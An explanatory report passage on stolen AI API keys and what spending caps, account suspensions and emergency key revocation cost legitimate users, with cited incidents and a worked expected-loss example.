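The same records can reveal keys and accounts that the intruder added, and may identify the relay, which can help the provider find other victims. Railway's investigators believe their intruder wanted AI keys to sell to relays, which would use them for distillation. That would be a two-role market, though Cooper and colleagues don't identify a buyer or describe a sale.

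### What strict limits cost legitimate users

A hard cap can turn a theft into an outage, because once a thief has used up the month's allowance, the owner's programs stop working until the owner raises the limit or the next month begins. Auth0 points out that this may cost a business more than the AI bill if important work depends on the model. Separate limits for each project reduce the problem, because a thief with one project's key can't use up the allowance of the others.

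Caps can also malfunction without any theft. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini customer reports being cut off after spending ¥9,089. In *Tier 2 upgrade not propagating to API backend* (2026), another customer describes more than eight days of refused requests after spending about $250 of an expected $2,000 limit. These individual complaints don't show how common such errors are.

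Suspending a whole account can do far more damage. Webhosting.today (2026) reports that an automated system at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account in May 2026, taking Railway offline for about eight hours. Google restored the account within seven minutes of Railway's emergency request, but Railway needed the rest of the night to bring its services back. SecurityBrief UK reports that Google Cloud tries to slow only the suspicious traffic and treats suspension as a last resort.

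Emergency revocation can also disrupt a customer's own service. When Railway told customers to replace their keys in October, it had paused all deployments, so they couldn't release new versions of their programs. It restored deployments for everyone about 26 hours later. A customer who cancelled a key immediately might have had a broken program until then.

Whether a strict cap is worth having depends on what an interruption would cost. Suppose a small business has a 1 per cent chance each year of an $80,000 theft, an expected loss of $800. A cap would prevent nearly all of that loss, but has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly stopping the business for a day, which would cost $2,000. The interruption would then cost an expected $100, so the cap is worth having. For a company that loses $1 million in a day offline, the same 5 per cent chance would cost an expected $50,000, and it would do better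 with fast alerts and staff who can respond at night.

The agency in InfoQ's report expected its chatbot to cost less than $100. A cap at that amount would have avoided more than 99 per cent of the $14,000 bill if it had taken effect promptly, but Amazon's budgets could have responded a day late.
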